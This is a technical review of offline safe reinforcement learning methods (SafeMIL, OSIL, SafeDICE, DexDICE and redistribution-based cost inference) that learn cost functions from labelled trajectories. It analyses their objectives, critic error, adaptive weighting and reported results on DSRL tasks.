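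Suppose a policy's true cost is 15, the learned costs along its path add up to 11, and the critic estimates 8. The estimate is 7 units too low, with 4 units due to the cost model and 3 to the critic. If several critics train on the same learned cost, they all inherit the same 4-unit error, so it can't be detected from their disagreement. A policy that minimises $\hat Q$ favours actions where either error is negative.

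### Learning a cost from bad trajectories

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses a learned cost only to decide which recorded trajectories a policy should copy. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) also trains a critic on its learned cost, and the policy minimises the critic's estimate.

Both methods start from a few "non-preferred" trajectories, which earn high rewards at a high cost, and a larger unlabelled set with high rewards and varied costs. The researchers took both sets from DSRL and removed all reward and cost records. The cost model is a network that gives every state-action pair a number between 0 and 1. For a trajectory $\tau$, let $C(\tau)$ be the discounted sum of these numbers. The model learns from comparisons between a non-preferred trajectory $\tau_N$ and an unlabelled one $\tau_U$, using the probability

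$$p = \frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)} + e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

Training pushes $p$ towards 1. The value of $p$ is 0.5 if the two totals are equal and 0.73 if the non-preferred trajectory costs one unit more. To save computation, both methods compare pieces of trajectories that are 5 or 10 steps long.

Some unlabelled trajectories are as bad as the non-preferred ones, so a single comparison can be wrong. SafeMIL therefore compares the average costs of two bags of 128 trajectory pieces each. If a fifth of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, a bag of $K$ complete unlabelled trajectories contains at least one safe trajectory with probability $1 - 0.8^K$, which is 20% for $K = 1$ and 97% for $K = 16$. Larger bags produced safer policies on a swimming task, but bags of 1 and 8 produced marginally safer policies on a navigation task.

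OSIL compares single pieces and adds a contrastive loss, which gives steps from the same trajectory similar representations. Without this loss, the policies incurred higher costs on every task except swimming.

The probability $p$ depends only on the difference between two totals. A model that assigns 0 to safe steps and 0.5 to dangerous steps therefore fits the comparisons as well as one that assigns 0.5 to safe steps and 1 to dangerous steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second model's long-term costs are 50 higher. A cost learned this way can be used to rank behaviour, but not to check whether a policy meets a limit of, say, 10 collisions.

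Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers constraints from an expert's behaviour, has a similar problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts an inferred cost as feasible if the best policy under it reproduces what the expert does. Many different cost functions can pass this test.

### SafeMIL: reweighting without a critic

SafeMIL trains its policy by weighted behaviour cloning:

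$$\min_\pi \sum_{\tau} w(\tau) \sum_t \ell_\pi(s_t,a_t), \qquad w(\tau) = e^{-C(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\ell_\pi$ is the cloning loss for one recorded step, and the sum runs over the unlabelled trajectories. Burnwal and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5$, so a trajectory with a learned cost of 1 counts about 55 times as much as one with a learned cost of 3.

No target depends on another value estimate, so there is no bootstrapping error. The method also never evaluates an unrecorded action. If the cost model underestimates a trajectory's cost by 1, that trajectory still gets 7.4 times the weight it should. But such errors can only make the policy copy the wrong recorded behaviour, and an equal error on every trajectory leaves the relative weights unchanged.

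Discounting also distorts the weights. A learned cost of 1 at the first step lowers a trajectory's weight by 86%, while the same cost 300 steps later lowers it by only 9%. A trajectory that becomes dangerous late can therefore keep most of its weight.

SafeDICE, an earlier method that both papers use for comparison, also reweights recorded actions. It trains a classifier to tell non-preferred data from unlabelled data. Let $d$ be the classifier's output for a state-action pair, and suppose that a share $\kappa$ of the unlabelled data is non-preferred and the rest is safe. The pair's frequency in the safe part, relative to its frequency in all the unlabelled data, is then

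$$\frac{1-(1+\kappa)\,d}{(1-\kappa)(1-d)}$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, a pair that is equally common in both datasets gets a ratio of 1. A pair that is twice as common in the non-preferred data gets 0, because the non-preferred share accounts for all its appearances in the other dataset. SafeDICE uses a value function to turn these ratios into cloning weights, and it evaluates that function only at recorded states.

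SafeDICE assumes two kinds of data, which is a weakness. A trajectory with a moderate cost may look unlike the worst ones, and SafeDICE then treats it as safe.

The next table gives each policy's average cost per episode in the SafeMIL experiments, minus that of a reference policy, COptiDICE trained with the true rewards and costs. In "preference-weighted" cloning, the weight is a learned reward that favours unlabelled trajectories over non-preferred ones.

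| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | Preference-weighted | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2dVelocity | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| AntVelocity | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| PointButton1 | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four of the six tasks, with returns close to or above the reference's. On PointCircle2 it did much worse than preference-weighted cloning, and the average cost of its worst 20% of runs was 107 higher than the reference's. SafeDICE had a higher cost than plain cloning on three tasks, even though these datasets met its assumption that all trajectories are either low-cost or high-cost.

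### OSIL: minimising a learned cost critic

OSIL trains a cost critic with the target

$$y = \hat c(s,a) + \gamma\, \hat Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

and trains the policy to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\hat Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the unlabelled dataset and $s_0$ a starting state. This is the structure of TD3+BC with a cost critic in place of the reward critic. If the code follows the formula, the cost term acts directly only on the policy's first action and affects later ones through the network's shared weights.

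The cloning term also replaces the reward. Burnwal and colleagues assume that the unlabelled trajectories earn high rewards, and prove that a policy $\pi$ close to the behaviour policy $\pi_U$ can't lose too much:

$$J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_U) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_U,\pi)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action, and $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the largest KL divergence in any state. With $\epsilon = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a divergence of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 20. The algorithm controls only the average divergence over recorded states, so it may depart further from the data in rare states.

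OSIL's critic uses the policy's own next action in its target, but its loss has no pessimism term to raise the estimated cost of actions missing from the data. Only the cloning term and the weight $\alpha$ limit how far the policy can exploit an underestimated cost. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) does include a pessimism term. It trains a network to score how safe a state is, with a penalty modelled on conservative Q-learning that lowers the scores of states that randomly sampled actions would reach.

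### The adaptive weight

OSIL adjusts $\alpha$ by comparing the critic's estimates for recorded actions with those for the policy's actions:

$$\alpha = \frac{\bar\alpha}{\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(\hat Q(s_i,a_i) - \hat Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right)}$$

The states $s_i$ are starting states, and the base weight $\bar\alpha$ is 0.01 for the velocity tasks and 0.005 for navigation. Suppose the base weight is 0.01 and the cost of the policy's action appears one unit higher than that of the recorded action in every state. The denominator is then $e^{-1} = 0.37$, and $\alpha$ rises to 0.027. If the cost appears one unit lower instead, $\alpha$ falls to 0.0037.

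Burnwal and colleagues designed this rule to balance safety against reward. The formula also implies an effect on bootstrapping error, which they don't report. When the critic underestimates an action's cost, the policy moves towards that action, the weight on cost falls, and the pull towards the action weakens.

For example, suppose the recorded action is 0, the cloning loss is half the squared distance from it, and the estimated cost falls by 50 for each unit of distance in one direction. With a fixed weight of 0.01, the policy settles at 0.5, where the estimated cost is 25 units lower than at the recorded action. With the adaptive weight, treated as constant within each update, it settles at 0.047, where the estimated cost is only 2.4 units lower.

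The rule doesn't distinguish a false reduction in cost from a real one, so it holds the policy back just as much when the lower-cost action is truly safer. It also averages exponentials, which gives outliers a large influence. In a batch of 128 states, suppose the policy's action has an estimated cost 8 units lower in one state and equal in the rest. The weight then falls from 0.01 to about 0.0004 for the whole batch, including any state where the policy takes a real risk.

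A Lagrange multiplier also falls when the critic underestimates cost, but the policy then becomes freer to pursue reward through riskier actions. In OSIL, the policy instead returns to copying the data. The protection this gives depends on how safe the recorded behaviour is, and in the unlabelled sets that behaviour had an average cost of 39 to 130 per episode.

Any constant that the cost model adds to every step cancels in the comparison, so the rule doesn't need the true level of cost. But the scale of the learned cost matters. If all the learned costs double, an apparent saving of one unit becomes two units, and the weight falls to 0.0014 instead of 0.0037.

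### OSIL's results

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on the same six tasks, with five training runs per task. Averaged over the tasks, its excess cost over a reference policy was nearly 2.8 times lower than the best baseline's, with similar returns. OSIL was about as safe as the reference, even though the reference had trained with the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE did about as badly as plain cloning on most tasks, perhaps because this time the data contained intermediate costs.

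They also ran OSIL with the true per-step costs in place of the learned ones, which removes the cost model's error and keeps the rest of the method. Separately, they compared each recorded trajectory's predicted total cost with its true total.

| Task | Predicted totals match true totals | Effect of using the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2dVelocity, AntVelocity | Yes | Almost none |
| SwimmerVelocity | Partly | Almost none |
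| PointCircle2 | Yes | Better performance |
| PointGoal1, PointButton1 | Partly | Higher reward |

How closely the learned cost's trajectory totals matched the true totals didn't reliably predict how well it worked for training. On PointCircle2 the totals matched, but the true cost still gave a better policy. A model can get a trajectory's total right while assigning the cost to the wrong steps. The totals also cover only recorded trajectories, whereas training the policy requires accurate costs for the actions it chooses. On the swimming task, the totals matched only partly, yet the learned cost worked as well as the true one.

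Unlike the studies of underestimated cost, neither test compares $\hat Q$ with the costs the trained policy incurs, so the critic's own error remains unknown.

Most of the remaining tests used only PointCircle2:

- **Base weight.** Burnwal and colleagues tried five values from 0.0001 to 0.1. OSIL was sensitive to the choice, but the adaptive rule consistently gave lower costs than a fixed weight.
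- **Wrong labels.** With 20% of the non-preferred trajectories replaced by ordinary ones, OSIL still beat all the baselines. Its results got worse as the share of wrong labels rose to 50%.
- **Less data.** Performance declined gradually as the non-preferred set shrank from 50 trajectories to 5, and as the unlabelled set shrank from 673 to 100. OSIL stayed ahead of the baselines throughout.

When the non-preferred trajectories had low rewards as well as high costs, neither OSIL nor any baseline learned a safe policy on PointCircle2 or PointGoal1. Burnwal and colleagues point out that an agent can earn a low reward in many ways, such as standing still or circling, and a few examples can't cover them all. The cost model can also separate the two datasets by detecting poor performance rather than danger. The unlabelled set still consisted mostly of high-reward trajectories, many with high costs,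 and the policies copied those.

### The missing test of the anchor

None of OSIL's ablations removes the cloning loss, so they don't test whether it is necessary. The sweep of the base weight comes closest, since a larger base weight makes the cloning loss relatively weaker. But for this sweep OSIL reports only the final return and cost, not whether the critic's estimates became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data.

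Deleting the cloning loss wouldn't settle the question either, because that loss is the only part of the objective that makes the policy do the task. Without it, a robot could avoid a speeding cost by standing still, and its measured cost would be low even if the critic were badly wrong. A more informative test would weaken the cloning loss in steps and, at each step, compare the critic's estimate with both the learned and the true costs along the policy's path.

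### Why the two methods can't be ranked

OSIL and SafeMIL share authors, tasks and most network settings, but comparing their results is not a reliable test of whether a cost critic helps. Neither set of experiments includes the other method, and the datasets differ. SafeMIL's 200 unlabelled trajectories come only from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the high-reward data. On PointCircle2, these groups have average costs of 12 and 255, and such a clear separation makes it easier to copy only the safest trajectories. OSIL's unlabelled set for that task contains all 673 high-reward trajectories, with an average cost of 130.

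The results also use different cost scales. Zero is COptiDICE's cost in the SafeMIL results and CDT's cost in the OSIL results. OSIL also sets the highest episode cost to 1, while SafeMIL keeps the original units. A policy that scores 0 on either scale is not necessarily safe. On PointButton1, even plain cloning had a lower cost than COptiDICE.

Subtracting the reference policy's cost also makes ratios misleading. On Walker2dVelocity, SafeDICE's 6.9 is nearly six times SafeMIL's 1.2. If the reference policy had a cost of 20, the actual costs would be 26.9 and 21.2, and SafeDICE's would be only 27% higher. The same problem affects SafeMIL's headline median improvement of 3.7 times and OSIL's 2.8.

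### Spreading one label over many steps

A supervisor who stops a robot at its first dangerous step gives one label for the whole trajectory, with no cost for the steps that led there. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues turn this label into per-step costs in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026). They train a network to predict from the first part of a trajectory whether it will end in a violation. Each step's cost is the change in this prediction, and the last step's cost is adjusted so that the total matches the label.

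If the predictions for an unsafe trajectory are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1. The third step gets the highest cost because the danger became clear there. For a safe trajectory with predictions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the costs are 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. Because costs can be negative, a floor at zero is no longer valid for the critic.

Gelo and colleagues prove that the inferred costs leave the best constrained policy unchanged, however inaccurate the network is. The proof requires the totals to match for every trajectory, but the correction at the last step needs a label, and a new policy's trajectories have no labels. The proof also uses undiscounted totals. At $\gamma = 0.99$, moving a cost of 1 from step 100 to step 50 raises its discounted value from 0.37 to 0.61.

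Their experiments used a driving simulator and a robot arm that must avoid a hazard. They trained the same anchored method, BCQ-Lagrangian, on either the original labels or the inferred costs, so only the cost signal differed. With the inferred costs, violations fell roughly fivefold, with no significant loss of return. The critic trained on the original labels predicted near-zero costs even very close to other vehicles, while the one trained on inferred costs predicted costs that rose gradually on approach. This fits the problem of rare and delayed costs, because a cost inferred at an earlier step has to propagate through fewer backups.

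The inferred costs were also less sensitive to shifting the stop labels and to flipping a random 20% of them. But the researchers varied the cost budget and reported the policy with the fewest violations, which presumably required running the policies. They compared the inferred costs with the distance to the nearest vehicle on only three trajectories. The network learns which situations precede a violation, not which actions cause it.

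### Existing methods trained on inferred costs

In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) tested existing offline methods with inferred costs in place of recorded ones. For each of the 38 DSRL tasks, they had ten safe trajectories, ten high-reward trajectories and a large unlabelled set. They trained a classifier to tell the safe trajectories from the unlabelled ones and converted its output into a cost of 0 or 1 for each step.

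One of the methods was FISOR-IL, an imitation version of FISOR. According to Tabbara and Sibai, FISOR learns from the data whether a violation can still be avoided from each state, and uses implicit Q-learning to protect against unrecorded actions. Trained on the inferred costs, FISOR-IL met the limit on only four of the 38 tasks, and its average cost ranged from 1.41 to 2.25 times the limit across the three task groups. Protection against unrecorded actions can't correct a wrong per-step cost, but this result alone doesn't show that wrong costs caused the violations.

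TraC, which learns by classifying trajectories, trained on inferred rewards as well as inferred costs. It met the cost limit on 29 tasks but earned little reward: its average scores for the three groups were between 0.19 and 0.35.

Seo and colleagues' own method, DexDICE, does not infer a cost. It copies high-reward behaviour but gives more weight to actions that resemble the safe demonstrations, and it met the limit on 31 tasks. The classifier has the same problem as the comparisons in OSIL and SafeMIL, because the unlabelled data also contain safe behaviour. An action missing from ten safe trajectories may be dangerous, or it may be safe and absent by chance.
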